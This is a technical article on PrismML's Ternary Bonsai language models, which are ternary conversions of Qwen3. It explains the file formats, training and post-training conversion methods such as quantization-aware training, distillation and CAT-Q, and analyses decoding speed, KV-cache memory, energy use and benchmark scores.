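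Users have made their own conversions. vinpix's *Bonsai-8B-llama.cpp* offers the 8B model as a 2.50 GB file in llama.cpp's TQ2_0 format and a 2.99 GB file in Q2_K, a common 2-bit format that runs on many kinds of GPU. When vinpix made the files, TQ2_0 worked only on CPUs. llama.cpp's *metal : add TQ2_0 support* has since added support for it on Apple's GPUs.

Ordinary conversion to Q2_K damages a ternary model. The converter spaces four levels evenly from −s to +s, at −s, −s/3, +s/3 and +s. None of these is zero, so every zero weight becomes about a third as large as a nonzero one. In vinpix's test, only 33% of the weights kept their original sign, counting zero as a separate sign. vinpix avoided this by choosing the stored numbers so that three of the levels are exactly −s, 0 and +s.

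The vinpix page's claim that its files are lossless is doubtful, because both files use one scale for every 256 weights, where Bonsai uses two. The two files have nearly identical perplexities, 12.31 and 12.30, but vinpix did not test PrismML's original file.

Both files also keep the embeddings and LM head at about 4 bits, because vinpix believes these parts are not ternary in the original. PrismML lists them as ternary, and the size of its file supports this. At 2.125 bits each, 8.19 billion weights take up the full 2.18 GB, which leaves no room to store the 1.2 billion weights in the embeddings and LM head at higher precision.

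## How a trained Qwen3 model becomes ternary

PrismML names Qwen3-8B as the base model on the download page for Ternary Bonsai 8B, and names Qwen3-4B as the base for the 4B model. The 1.7B model almost certainly comes from Qwen3-1.7B, since both are 3.44 GB with 16-bit weights. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 license, which allowed PrismML to convert it.

Bonsai has Qwen3's architecture, in the usual sense of how the layers are arranged. The 8B model has 36 blocks, 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, just like Qwen3 8B. On the download page for the 1-bit model, *Bonsai 8B gguf*, PrismML gives the architecture as "Qwen3-8B dense". PrismML added the weight format and a way of finding ternary weights that work. The launch material makes the connection to Qwen3 easy to miss. The announcement mentions Qwen3 8B only as a competitor that scores higher, and the press release refers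 to PrismML's "proprietary architecture".

PrismML was more open about a later release, stating in the first sentence of *Announcing Bonsai 27B* that the model is based on Qwen3.6 27B.

### What PrismML has disclosed

PrismML's announcement refers readers to a whitepaper for "full technical details of our training, evaluation, and benchmarking processes". However, PrismML's *Community & Resources* describes the ternary 8B whitepaper as covering the 1.58-bit representation, the group scales and the benchmark results, and lists a "training approach" only for the whitepapers on the 1-bit 8B model and the 27B models.

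According to bopi-bot's *1-bit Bonsai 8B* (2026), an automated summary, the 1-bit whitepaper contains no training details and attributes the method to "proprietary Caltech intellectual property". The summary puts several of the model's benchmark scores in the wrong rows, so it is weak evidence on fine points, but PrismML uses the same phrase in its press release for the 1-bit models.

The only concrete fact about the process in the same press release is that PrismML trained the 1-bit model on Google's v4 TPUs, which are chips designed for machine learning. According to PrismML's documentation on file formats, the company trained Bonsai with groups of 128 weights.

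PrismML does not say in its announcement or on its 8B download page what text it used for the conversion, how much it used, how long the process took, or how it chose the digits and scales. The finished weights alone are not enough to repeat the conversion on another model. Other groups have published their methods, which show the options and roughly what resources they require.

### Why plain rounding fails

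The simplest method is to round every weight of the finished model with a fixed rule such as absmean. Wang and colleagues, the Intel researchers who developed CAT-Q, tested this on Qwen3 4B. Across five multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, the 16-bit model averaged 68.3% and the ternary model 40.2%, where guessing would score about 35%. On WinoGrande, which has two options per question, the ternary model scored 50.7%, no better than guessing. The researchers applied the rule inside an existing post-training method, so rounding alone would probably do no better.

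Popular methods for 4-bit quantization also fail at very low precision. In the same study, AWQ at 2 bits reduced the score of Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, from 69.0% to 35.8%. GPTQ at 2 bits reduced the 70B version's score from 76.5% to 34.4%.

A fixed rule causes more error than necessary because it rounds each weight without regard to the others. Suppose a layer has two weights of 0.018, the scale is 0.04 and the threshold is 0.02, so both weights become zero. If their inputs usually rise and fall together, so that both are about x, the layer's output loses about 0.036x. Rounding one weight up to 0.04 would instead contribute 0.04x, which is much closer to the original, even though that weight's error grows from 0.018 to 0.022.

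A program can find such combinations only by running text through the model and looking at the results, as both post-training quantization and quantization-aware training do.

### Training with rounded weights

Quantization-aware training keeps two versions of each weight. One is a high-precision number, w, which is not part of the finished model. The other, ŵ, is the ternary weight that w rounds to. The model makes its predictions with ŵ, and the loss, L, measures how bad those predictions are.

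Training normally computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss (the gradient), then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Rounding prevents this because a small change in w usually leaves ŵ unchanged, so the true gradient for w is zero. At a threshold, ŵ jumps and the gradient does not exist.

The usual solution is the straight-through estimator. It takes the gradient for ŵ and applies it to w, as if no rounding had happened:

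w ← w − η × ∂L/∂ŵ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Wang and colleagues report that BitNet b1.58, TriLM and Tequila, three leading approaches to ternary training, all use this method.

In this example, the scale is 0.04, the threshold is 0.02 and the hidden weight is 0.0188, so the digit is 0. The weight's input is 2, and the layer's output is 0.25 too low. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for ŵ is the error times the input, or −0.25 × 2 = −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.001, each step adds 0.0005 to the hidden weight. The table assumes the input, the scale and all other weights stay the same.

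| Step | Hidden weight | Digit | Weight the model uses | Error in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0188 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.0193 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.0198 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.0203 | +1 | 0.04 | −0.17 |

The first two steps don't change the model's behaviour, but they add up in the hidden weight. At the third step, the hidden weight crosses the threshold, the digit changes from 0 to +1, and the output rises by 0.04 × 2 = 0.08. Without the hidden copy, each addition of 0.0005 would round back to zero and the weight could never change.

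The savings from ternary weights all come after training, when the developers keep the digits and scales and discard the hidden weights. During training, a common setup needs 16 bytes of memory per weight to hold the weight, its gradient and the running averages that the training program maintains. For 8.19 billion weights, that is about 131 GB, more than any single consumer graphics card has.

A training step with this method may overshoot or have no effect, because the gradient describes what a small change in ŵ would do, but ŵ can only change in jumps. Some hidden weights get stuck between the two thresholds, where they contribute nothing. Georganas and colleagues describe Tequila, a method from 2026, as a way to bring these weights back into use and make training more stable.

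Another practical consequence is that training the Bonsai models further seems to require a higher learning rate than usual. electroglyph's *ternary_QAT* is a small software package for this training, and its description mentions no connection to PrismML. electroglyph recommends a learning rate 10 to 50 times higher than for ordinary fine-tuning, and found about 0.0007 to be the lowest usable value. The example above suggests why, since at a learning rate of 0.00002 the hidden weight would need 121 steps to cross the threshold instead of three.

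Weights from PrismML's published files have to move even further before their digits change. They start at exactly −s, 0 or +s, so with thresholds halfway between these values, each weight has to move by half the scale.

### Distillation

Training also needs a target, which in ordinary language-model training is the next token in the text. Distillation instead uses the predictions of another model, called the teacher. In a conversion, the teacher is normally the original 16-bit model. The compressed model, called the student, learns to give every possible next token the same probability as the teacher does.

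A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. Suppose there are only three tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The divergence is 0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.2 × ln 1 + 0.1 × ln(1/3), or about 0.126. It would be zero if both models gave the same probabilities.

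If the text continues with the first token, ordinary training uses only the 0.5 probability that the student gave it. Distillation also penalizes the student for giving the third token three times the teacher's probability. Each position in the text therefore provides more information about how the original model behaves. This is useful for a company in PrismML's position because Alibaba published Qwen3's weights but not its training data.

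Distillation works well with quantization-aware training. The student computes with rounded weights, the divergence is the loss, and the straight-through estimator passes the gradient to the hidden weights. Wang and colleagues trace the combination to TernaryBERT, a 2020 project that made a small language model ternary during fine-tuning. Distillation can also repair a model after rounding, as it did for Sukthanker and Cameron's compressed Qwen3 1.7B.

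### How much training it takes

Ternary training from scratch is the most expensive option, because the model has to learn language as well as adapt to the format. Besides the BitNet models, the main example is TriLM, a family of models with 99 million to 3.9 billion weights each, trained on 300 billion tokens. Training on the trillions of tokens used for commercial models would cost far more.

Starting from a finished model avoids most of that expense. ParetoQ, a 2025 study of training at 1 to 4 bits, supports this approach. *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (Ogilvy, 2026) summarizes ParetoQ as finding that a fixed training budget is best spent mostly at full precision, with a short period of low-bit training at the end. A developer who starts from Qwen3 doesn't have to pay for the full-precision training.

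Ogilvy instead trains a model from scratch. Ogilvy argues that a trained network needs about 3.5 to 4 bits per weight, so compressing an existing model below that loses information. On this view, a larger network trained at low precision from the start can spread the same information over more weights. The method sets each group of 64 weights to 1, 2, 4 or 8 bits during training. On simple children's stories, a model with 131 million weights at an average of 1.82 bits reached a perplexity of 4.2, slightly better than the 4.4 of a 16-bit model with 55 million weights. It also took up 3.8 times less storage.

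Ogilvy objects that the original weights never adapted to the format. This is a stronger argument against rounding a finished model than against retraining one, because quantization-aware training gives the weights a chance to adapt. How much training they need is less clear. Tequila used 10 billion tokens to convert Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion weights, which is a thirtieth of the tokens used to train TriLM but still far more than post-training methods use.

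### CAT-Q and conversion without retraining

Wang and colleagues presented CAT-Q at ICML 2026. It converts a finished model using 512 samples of web text with 2,048 tokens each, about a million tokens in total. CAT-Q keeps the original weights fixed and learns three numbers for each group of 128 weights, so it adjusts about 2.3% as many values as training every weight would.

The three numbers are a shift, a scale and a threshold, which the researchers together call learnable modulation. CAT-Q subtracts the shift from each weight, divides by the scale and compares the result with the threshold. Suppose the scale is 0.03, the threshold is 0.5 and the weight is 0.017. With no shift, the result is 0.57 and the digit is +1. With a shift of 0.006, the result is 0.37 and the digit is 0. The finished model uses the digit times the scale and leaves out the shift, so the shift needs no extra storage.

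The other component, softened ternarization, deals with the sudden jumps that rounding causes. Instead of rounding from the start, CAT-Q passes each scaled weight through a smooth curve:

f(w) = [tanh(k(w − Δ)) + tanh(k(w + Δ))] / (2 tanh k)

Δ is the threshold and k controls how sharp the curve is. When k is close to zero, f(w) is nearly equal to w. As k increases, the curve turns into a staircase with steps at −1, 0 and +1. These values are calculated for a threshold of 0.5:

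| Scaled weight | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

CAT-Q goes through the samples 60 times. During the first 48 passes, k gradually rises to 30, and the last 12 use true rounding. CAT-Q works on a few neighbouring layers at a time, adjusting the three numbers to keep the layers' output close to that of the original layers. This resembles distillation, but the target is the original layers' output rather than the final prediction.

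On Qwen3 4B, adding learnable modulation raised the average from 40.2% to 53.2%, and adding softened ternarization raised it to 57.1%. Using more text raised it further, to 58.8% with 1,024 samples.

Wang and colleagues compared these results with those of models trained for much longer. All scores are averages over the same five tests.

| Ternary model | How its developers made it | Tokens | Average |
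|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58 3.9B | Training from scratch | 100 billion | 54.2% |
| TriLM 3.9B | Training from scratch | 300 billion | 56.6% |
| Tequila 3B | Retraining of Llama 3 | 10 billion | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B with CAT-Q | Post-training conversion | 1 million | 57.1% |
| BitNet b1.58 7B | Training from scratch | 100 billion | 57.4% |
| TernaryLLM 8B | Training with distillation | 1 trillion | 60.0% |
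| Qwen3 8B with CAT-Q | Post-training conversion | 1 million | 61.8% |

The researchers describe this as a 100,000-fold reduction in training tokens compared with BitNet. That is true of the conversion step, but CAT-Q starts from Qwen3, which had already been trained on trillions of tokens, whereas BitNet was trained from scratch. The comparison shows that converting a good model takes little additional training, not that a million tokens can replace 100 billion. CAT-Q also makes 60 passes over its million tokens, so the reduction in tokens processed is closer to 1,600-fold.

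CAT-Q's ternary Qwen3 models still scored below the originals, by 10.4 points at 1.7B, 11.2 at 4B and 9.8 at 8B. The ternary 8B model scored 61.8%, almost the same as the 16-bit 1.7B model's 61.4%. Larger models generally lost less, with Qwen3 32B dropping 5.2 points and Llama 2 70B dropping 3.8. Qwen3 235B lost 10.5, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The other two models of this type also lost about 10 points.

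Conversion takes little compute. Models from 1.7B to 235B took 1 to 60 hours, depending on size, on eight NVIDIA A100 data-centre GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, or 8 to 480 GPU-hours. Models of 14B and above needed at least eight hours (64 GPU-hours), so an 8B model should take less than that.

Some methods need even less. *RoleQ* describes a conversion that takes a few GPU-hours and arranges the scales according to what each part of the network does. OneBit AI, a small company, did the conversion on a home graphics card. *Scaling Post-Training Ternarization to Qwen3-8B* (Malik, Devan and Mehra, 2026) describes converting the 8B model on an RTX 5070 with 12 GB of memory, using 64 text samples.

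Their method first rotates the weights, which mixes them so that they are easier to approximate with three values. It then converts the weights one column at a time, adjusting the remaining columns to make up for the errors. This step comes from GPTQ, which builds on the same idea as Hassibi and Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon.

The 8B model's average on eight tests fell from 72.4% to 64.6%. It lost only 2.4 points on BoolQ, where the answer is in a passage supplied with the question, but 14.6 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects. The company's earlier conversion, described in *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B* (2026), lost 3.3 points on BoolQ and 17.5 on MMLU. Conversion seems to harm a model's recall of facts stored in its weights more than its ability to use text supplied in the prompt. *RoleQ* reports the same weakness, and recovers about half of an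 8B model's loss on MMLU by giving some weights a second ternary digit.

OneBit AI's conversion is also less complete than PrismML's. It leaves the embeddings and LM head at 16 bits and adds offsets to the ternary values. It also gives some weights a second digit, about 3.6% of them in the layer the researchers measured. The packed 8B file is 8.85 GB, four times the size of Bonsai's.

### Which route PrismML probably took

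Public evidence suggests that PrismML used quantization-aware training, starting from Qwen3. The strongest evidence is PrismML's statement that it trained Bonsai with groups of 128 weights. A group size can only affect training if the training program rounds the weights or otherwise accounts for the format. The use of TPUs for the 1-bit model is also consistent with this, since converting an 8B model after training takes only a few GPUs for a few hours. Neither is conclusive. Companies sometimes use "trained" loosely, and CAT-Q also learns its scales in groups of 128 without retraining the weights.

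Three outside sources call the method quantization-aware training, but they may all be repeating the same information. Georganas and colleagues and Ogilvy cite only PrismML for this, and vinpix gives no source. bopi-bot calls the 1-bit method post-training, apparently because PrismML started from the standard Qwen3 8B, but quantization-aware training can also start from a finished model.

Benchmark results offer some indirect evidence that PrismML retrained the weights, which should limit the loss of knowledge. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, PrismML reports 83 for Qwen3 8B and 72.6 for Ternary Bonsai 8B. Guessing would score 25, so Bonsai keeps 82% of the original's margin over guessing. By the same calculation, Malik and colleagues' conversion keeps 71% on MMLU, even though its format is less strict, with 16-bit embeddings and a 16-bit LM head. The tests and scoring methods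 differ, so the gap is only suggestive.

A better post-training method could also explain it. Optimal Brain Surgeon was designed for networks that were already trained, and PrismML may have found a stronger version of that approach. It could also have combined the two methods by carefully converting the model first and then training it.

There is no comparable evidence about distillation. PrismML's announcement and 8B download page do not mention it, though it would be a natural choice. They also do not state how many tokens PrismML's method uses. Published alternatives for models of about this size use between 131,000 tokens (OneBit AI) and a trillion (TernaryLLM).

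## Speed, memory in use and energy

The fivefold speed-up that PrismML reports for Ternary Bonsai 8B on an M4 Pro comes from reading less data. The ternary model still does about as much arithmetic per token as the 16-bit one.

### The bandwidth ceiling

A chip has to reread the weights for every token because its on-chip caches can hold only a small part of an 8B model. It uses each weight once per token, in one multiplication and one addition. A 16-bit weight is two bytes, so the chip does about one operation per byte read. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives one to two operations per byte. Modern chips can do far more arithmetic than that in the time it takes to read a byte, so their arithmetic units spend most of the time waiting for data.

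This sets a limit on decoding speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

For a short text, the number of bytes read per token is roughly the size of the model file. The M4 Pro has a memory bandwidth of 273 GB/s, according to Apple (2024). Dividing that bandwidth by the file size gives a ceiling of 16.7 tokens a second for the 16-bit model (16.38 GB) and 125 for the ternary GGUF file (2.18 GB).

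PrismML's *Bonsai 8B mlx 1bit* lists 16 tokens a second for the 16-bit model. That is very close to the ceiling, so PrismML did not exaggerate the speed-up by choosing a slow baseline. The ternary model falls further short of its ceiling, which is 119 tokens a second for the 2.30 GB MLX file. PrismML's launch figure, measured with that file, is 82, and its *Ternary-Bonsai-8B-mlx-2bit* lists 83. With the GGUF file and llama.cpp, PrismML measured 76.

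The table splits the time per token into the time needed to read the file at full bandwidth and the remaining time. The speeds are PrismML's, and the other figures are calculated from those speeds and the file sizes.

| 8B model on an M4 Pro | File | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) | Reading time | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, MLX | 16.38 GB | 17 | 16 | 60.0 ms | 2.5 ms |
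| Ternary, MLX | 2.30 GB | 119 | 83 | 8.4 ms | 3.6 ms |
| Ternary, llama.cpp | 2.18 GB | 125 | 76 | 8.0 ms | 5.2 ms |
| 1-bit, MLX | 1.28 GB | 213 | 131 | 4.7 ms | 2.9 ms |

In MLX, all three versions take roughly 3 ms per token on top of the time spent reading the weights. This hardly matters for the 16-bit model, which spends 60 ms reading, but it is almost a third of the ternary model's total. This is why the ternary model runs only 5.2 times faster than the 16-bit model, although its file is 7.1 times smaller. The 3 ms figure is imprecise for the 16-bit model because PrismML rounds the speed to a whole number.

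Part of the remaining time goes to starting each operation on the GPU and coordinating it with the CPU. *BaseRT* (Rathnayaka, Waschkowski and Wesemann, 2026) reports tests, also on an M4 Pro, of software that reduces this overhead. With 4-bit models, the software was 1.56 times as fast as llama.cpp on Qwen3 0.6B, but only 1.15 times as fast on Llama 3.2 3B, where reading the weights takes up more of the time. Better software could therefore make Ternary Bonsai faster on the same Mac, but by at most about half.

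The file size only approximates what the chip reads. For each token, the chip reads just one row of the 8B model's embedding table. Skipping the rest leaves out nearly 8% of the model's weights and raises the ceilings to about 18 and 135 tokens a second. But programs rarely reach the full advertised bandwidth.

### Phones and other computers

The 16-bit model does not fit on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, so PrismML compares the ternary model with a 4-bit version on that phone. It reports 27 tokens a second for the ternary model and 14 for the 4-bit version, a speed-up of 1.9 times. For the 4B model, the reported speeds are 50 tokens a second for the ternary version and 27 at 4 bits.

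If the 4-bit versions use MLX's usual 4.5 bits per weight, the phone reads 56 to 65 GB of weights per second in all four cases. That consistency suggests memory bandwidth is the main limit on the phone too.

4-bit models are already common on personal computers, so the phone comparison is closer than the fivefold figure to what most users would gain. PrismML gives no 4-bit speed for the M4 Pro, but a 4.6 GB 4-bit model would take 17 ms to read. With 3 ms of overhead, each token would take 20 ms, or about 50 tokens a second. The ternary model would be about 1.7 times as fast.

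Others have measured the April models on different hardware. Users of oMLX, a program that runs MLX models on Macs, have published results on its pages from a Mac with the basic M4 chip (oMLX, *Ternary-Bonsai-8B*) and, on a separate page, from an M5 Max. Trillim (2026), a company that makes software for running models on CPUs, tested all three sizes the day after the launch.

| Hardware | Software | Who measured | Decoding (tokens/s) | Reading the prompt (tokens/s) |
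|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 Max, 40-core GPU | oMLX | User | 159 | 2,762 |
| M4 Pro, GPU | MLX | PrismML | 83 | 460 |
| M4 Pro, GPU | llama.cpp | PrismML | 76 | 455 |
| Mac Studio, CPU | Trillim | Trillim | 61 | 251 |
| M4, 10-core GPU | oMLX | User | 40 | 236 |
| M4 Pro, CPU | llama.cpp | PrismML | 32 | 146 |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max | MLX | PrismML | 27 | 363 |
| Intel i7 laptop, CPU | Trillim | Trillim | 9 | 34 |

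All these figures are for the ternary 8B model. The tests differ slightly, since PrismML and Trillim used 512-token prompts and the oMLX users used 1,024-token prompts. Trillim warns that heat and other programs affected its laptop results.

At 32 tokens a second, the M4 Pro's CPU reads about 70 GB of weights a second, a quarter of the chip's memory bandwidth. Unpacking the weights and doing the arithmetic are probably the main limits on its speed, as they were for the laptop processor in Intel's tests.

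The smaller models are faster. PrismML measured 133 tokens a second from the 4B model on the M4 Pro, 4.8 times as fast as the 16-bit version, which ran at 28. Trillim measured 156 tokens a second from the 1.7B model on the Mac Studio and 37 on the Intel laptop, so an ordinary laptop without a separate graphics card can generate text with it faster than most people read.

### Reading the prompt

When a model processes a prompt, it already has all the tokens, so it can process them together, reading each weight once and using it for hundreds of tokens. This raises the number of operations per byte, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, as *Profiling Large Language Model Inference on Apple Silicon* (2025) describes.

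Ternary weights speed up prompt processing only slightly, if at all. On the M4 Pro with MLX, the ternary 8B model processes 460 prompt tokens a second, compared with 434 for the 16-bit model. With llama.cpp, the ternary model is slightly slower than the 16-bit model, at 455 tokens a second compared with 490. On the iPhone, it processes 363 tokens a second, compared with 348 for the 4-bit version.

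The overall speed-up depends on the lengths of the input and output. For a 200-token summary of a 4,000-token document on the M4 Pro, assuming constant MLX speeds, the ternary model takes 8.7 seconds to process the document and 2.4 seconds to generate the summary, for a total of 11.1 seconds. The 16-bit model takes 9.2 and 12.5 seconds, for a total of 21.7 seconds, so the ternary model is about twice as fast. For a short question with a long answer, it is about five times as fast.

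Faster arithmetic, unlike smaller weights, mainly speeds up prompt processing. Apple's M5 chips have dedicated units for matrix multiplication. *BaseRT* (2026), a second paper from the same company as Rathnayaka and colleagues, explains that these units speed up prompt processing but not decoding while it is waiting for memory. In the oMLX results, the M5 Max processes prompts 12 times as fast as the M4 but generates text only four times as fast. The M5 Max also has four times as many GPU cores, so the matrix units account for only part of the difference in prompt speed.

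Generating several texts at once also lets the chip use each weight several times per read. If reading weights were the only limit, generating four texts would take hardly longer than generating one. But generating four at once raised the M4's total only from 40 to 48 tokens a second, and the M5 Max's from 159 to 232. With so little data to read, other work such as unpacking the weights and arithmetic probably takes up much of the time, or the software may not handle small batches well.

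### Do ternary models avoid multiplication?

The M4 Pro results show almost no gain in prompt processing speed. In theory, a ternary layer needs hardly any multiplication apart from the scales, so programs that took advantage of this might process prompts much faster.

Most software for ternary models still multiplies. With PrismML's format, a program unpacks each weight and then multiplies it by an activation, as it would with any other weight. Rathnayaka and colleagues describe how kernels that do this keep the benefit of a small file by unpacking the weights inside the calculation, so the expanded weights never go back to main memory.

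*Litespark Inference For CPUs* (Dade, Morri and colleagues, 2026) says that its kernels replace matrix multiplication with addition and subtraction, but the processor still performs full multiplications. The kernels store each ternary weight (−1, 0 or +1) as an 8-bit integer and use the processor's dot-product instructions, which multiply pairs of integers and add up the results. On Apple chips, one instruction does 16 of these multiply-adds. The 8-bit format also requires the processor to read four times as many bits per weight as a 2-bit format would.

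Georganas and colleagues' kernels for Intel hardware also use multiplication. The desktop version multiplies 8-bit digits by 8-bit activations, and the GPU version multiplies the digits by their scales before using the GPU's matrix units. Multiplying is sensible because these processors can multiply and add in a single instruction. Adding or subtracting separately for each weight would save no time and might need extra instructions to choose between the two.

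Lookup tables avoid most of the multiplication on ordinary processors. *Ternix* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses them to run a ternary version of Qwen3.5 9B. Three ternary digits have 27 possible combinations, so for every three inputs the program calculates all 27 possible sums in advance. If the inputs are 5, 2 and 7, the combination +1, 0, −1 gives 5 − 7 = −2. For each row of the weight matrix, the program can then look up the result in the same table instead of doing three multiplications. A matrix has thousands of rows, so building the table adds little computation. The program still multiplies to apply scales to the inputs and to each group's total.

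Ternix generates 32 tokens a second on a laptop with an Intel Core Ultra 5, while a 4-bit version of the same model in llama.cpp generates 10. The ternary file is only 2.4 times smaller, so the rest of the speed-up must come from the software, including the tables and the way Ternix divides work among the processor's cores.

Hardware designed for ternary weights could bring further gains. An adder is smaller than a multiplier and uses less energy, so such a chip could fit more arithmetic units into the same space. Xu and colleagues mention one design, T-SAR, which modifies the part of a processor that handles many numbers at once. This kind of hardware could speed up prompt processing, where arithmetic is the bottleneck, and unpack more compact formats without slowing down. Decoding would still require reading the whole file for every token, so shrinking the 8B file to its theoretical 1.75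 GB would raise the M4 Pro's ceiling to 156 tokens a second.

### What ternary weights do not compress

The KV cache is the largest part of a running model that Bonsai's format leaves unchanged. For every token of text so far, each of the 8B model's 36 blocks stores a key and a value for each of eight heads. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, one token needs:

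36 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes, or about 147 KB

After about 14,800 tokens, the cache is as large as the 2.18 GB of ternary weights. At the model's limit of 65,536 tokens, the cache takes up 9.7 GB.

| Length of text | KV cache | Total with ternary weights | Total with 16-bit weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 0.15 GB | 2.33 GB | 16.5 GB | 7.1 |
| 14,800 tokens | 2.18 GB | 4.36 GB | 18.6 GB | 4.3 |
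| 65,536 tokens | 9.66 GB | 11.8 GB | 26.0 GB | 2.2 |

These totals leave out temporary working memory. Both oMLX users measured a peak of 2.9 GB with the ternary model at 1,024 tokens of text. At 4,096 tokens, the peak rose to 3.3 GB on the M4 and 3.4 GB on the M5 Max. Both increases are close to the calculated 0.45 GB.

On an iPhone with 6 GB available, the 8B model's 2.30 GB MLX file leaves room for a cache of about 25,000 tokens, not counting working memory. A 4-bit version would leave room for about 9,500. The 4B model has the same number of blocks and key-value heads as the 8B model, and its cache grows just as fast. After 7,300 tokens, the cache takes up more memory than the 4B model's 1.07 GB of weights.

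A long text also slows decoding, because the chip must read the cache as well as the weights for each new token. *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026), a study of models on personal devices, identifies these two as the main sources of memory traffic. At 65,536 tokens, the M4 Pro's ceiling falls to 23 tokens a second for the ternary model and 10 for the 16-bit one. PrismML measured its speeds while generating 128 tokens, when the cache was still tiny.

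An oMLX user tested PrismML's 1-bit 8B model, which has the same architecture, with much longer texts on a Mac with an M5 chip. Its speed fell from 62 tokens a second at 1,024 tokens to 9 at about 65,000, while peak memory rose from 2.5 to 15.9 GB. That increase in memory is about 40% larger than the cache alone would explain, so the program must also have used extra working memory. The ternary model also slowed down in the M4 test, by a fifth between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens.

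Some programs can also quantize the KV cache. Storing it at 8 bits would halve it to 4.8 GB at the maximum length, but this works with 16-bit models too and may reduce accuracy.

### Energy

PrismML reports that the ternary 8B model uses 0.105 milliwatt-hours (mWh) per generated token on the M4 Pro and 0.132 mWh on the iPhone 17 Pro Max. One mWh is 3.6 joules, and multiplying joules per token by tokens per second gives power in watts. The last two columns use these calculations.

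| 8B model and device | Energy per token | Speed (tokens/s) | In joules | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, M4 Pro | 0.415 mWh | 16 | 1.49 J | 24 W |
| Ternary, M4 Pro | 0.105 mWh | 82 | 0.38 J | 31 W |
| 1-bit, M4 Pro | 0.074 mWh | 131 | 0.27 J | 35 W |
| Ternary, iPhone 17 Pro Max | 0.132 mWh | 27 | 0.48 J | 13 W |

On the Mac, the ternary model is 5.1 times as fast as the 16-bit model but only 4.0 times as energy-efficient, because it draws about 30% more power while running. It reads less from memory per second (about 190 GB, compared with about 260 GB for the 16-bit model), so the extra power must go mostly to the rest of the chip, which does five times as many calculations per second and also unpacks the weights.

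The 16-bit and ternary figures fit a rough model in which each token takes 0.08 J per GB of weights plus a fixed 0.2 J. For the 1-bit model, this predicts 0.30 J, close to the 0.27 J that PrismML reports. By this estimate, over half of the ternary model's energy does not depend on the size of its weights, so shrinking them further would save less and less. A 4-bit 8B model would use about 0.56 J per token, 1.5 times as much as the ternary one.

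Xu and colleagues found the same pattern on their Intel laptop. Ternix was 3.3 times as fast as the 4-bit version of the model it came from, but it drew 31.8 W instead of 26.0 W. Its energy use per token therefore fell only by a factor of 2.7, from about 2.7 J to about 1.0 J.

They also estimated the energy used by Ternix's arithmetic from the number of operations and the typical energy each one takes. The estimate was 0.12 millijoules per token, roughly 1/8,000 of what the laptop actually used. It leaves out memory, unpacking and everything else a processor does, so energy estimates based only on arithmetic are a poor guide to battery life.

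PrismML's energy figures cover generating text but not reading the prompt, where the saving is probably much smaller because the speed is almost the same. The iPhone figure is an estimate, not a hardware measurement, according to PrismML's page for the MLX file. If it is right, the phone uses more energy per token than the Mac, and continuous generation at 13 W would drain a 20 Wh battery in about an hour and a half.

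## PrismML's benchmark results and its intelligence density metric

PrismML measured speed and energy use on Apple devices, but it tested the models' quality on NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPUs. It ran the models with vLLM, a program for serving language models, and scored their answers with EvalScope, an open-source testing program from Alibaba's ModelScope project. PrismML says it used the same hardware, settings and scoring for every model.

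At launch, the software for PrismML's packed files ran only on CPUs and Apple GPUs, so PrismML presumably tested 16-bit copies of the ternary weights. The packing is lossless, so using these copies should make little or no difference to the scores.

PrismML averages six benchmarks, all with equal weight.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Answer multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects |
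| MuSR | Read a long story, such as a murder mystery, and reason out the answer to a multiple-choice question |
| GSM8K | Solve school-level arithmetic word problems |
| HumanEval+ | Write 164 short Python functions, which the test program then runs |
| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas |
| BFCL v3 | Pick the right software function for a request and fill in its inputs (tool calling) |

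Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode, in which they write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. This takes more time but usually raises scores on hard problems. PrismML does not mention the mode in its announcement or on the download pages for the April models, but it was probably off. bopi-bot's summary of the whitepaper for 1-bit Bonsai 8B lists thinking as disabled, and PrismML presumably kept the same settings, since it published identical scores for Qwen3 8B and three other models with both releases. If thinking was off, Qwen3 8B could probably score higher than the 79.3 PrismML reports, and the results don't show how well Ternary Bonsai performs on long reasoning.

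According to the same summary, the models always chose the most likely next token during testing. For everyday use of the 1-bit model, PrismML's *Bonsai-8B-GGUF-1bit* recommends settings that add some randomness, so users' results may differ a little from the test scores.

### Ternary Bonsai 8B and the original

The scores below are PrismML's. The last column is a calculation from them, which leaves out tool calling.

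| Model | MMLU-Redux | MuSR | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | IFEval | BFCL v3 | Average | Without BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 83.0 | 55.0 | 93.0 | 82.3 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 79.3 | 79.0 |
| Ternary Bonsai 8B | 72.6 | 56.2 | 91.0 | 77.4 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 75.5 | 75.8 |
| RNJ 8B | 75.5 | 50.4 | 93.7 | 84.2 | 73.8 | 61.1 | 73.1 | 75.5 |
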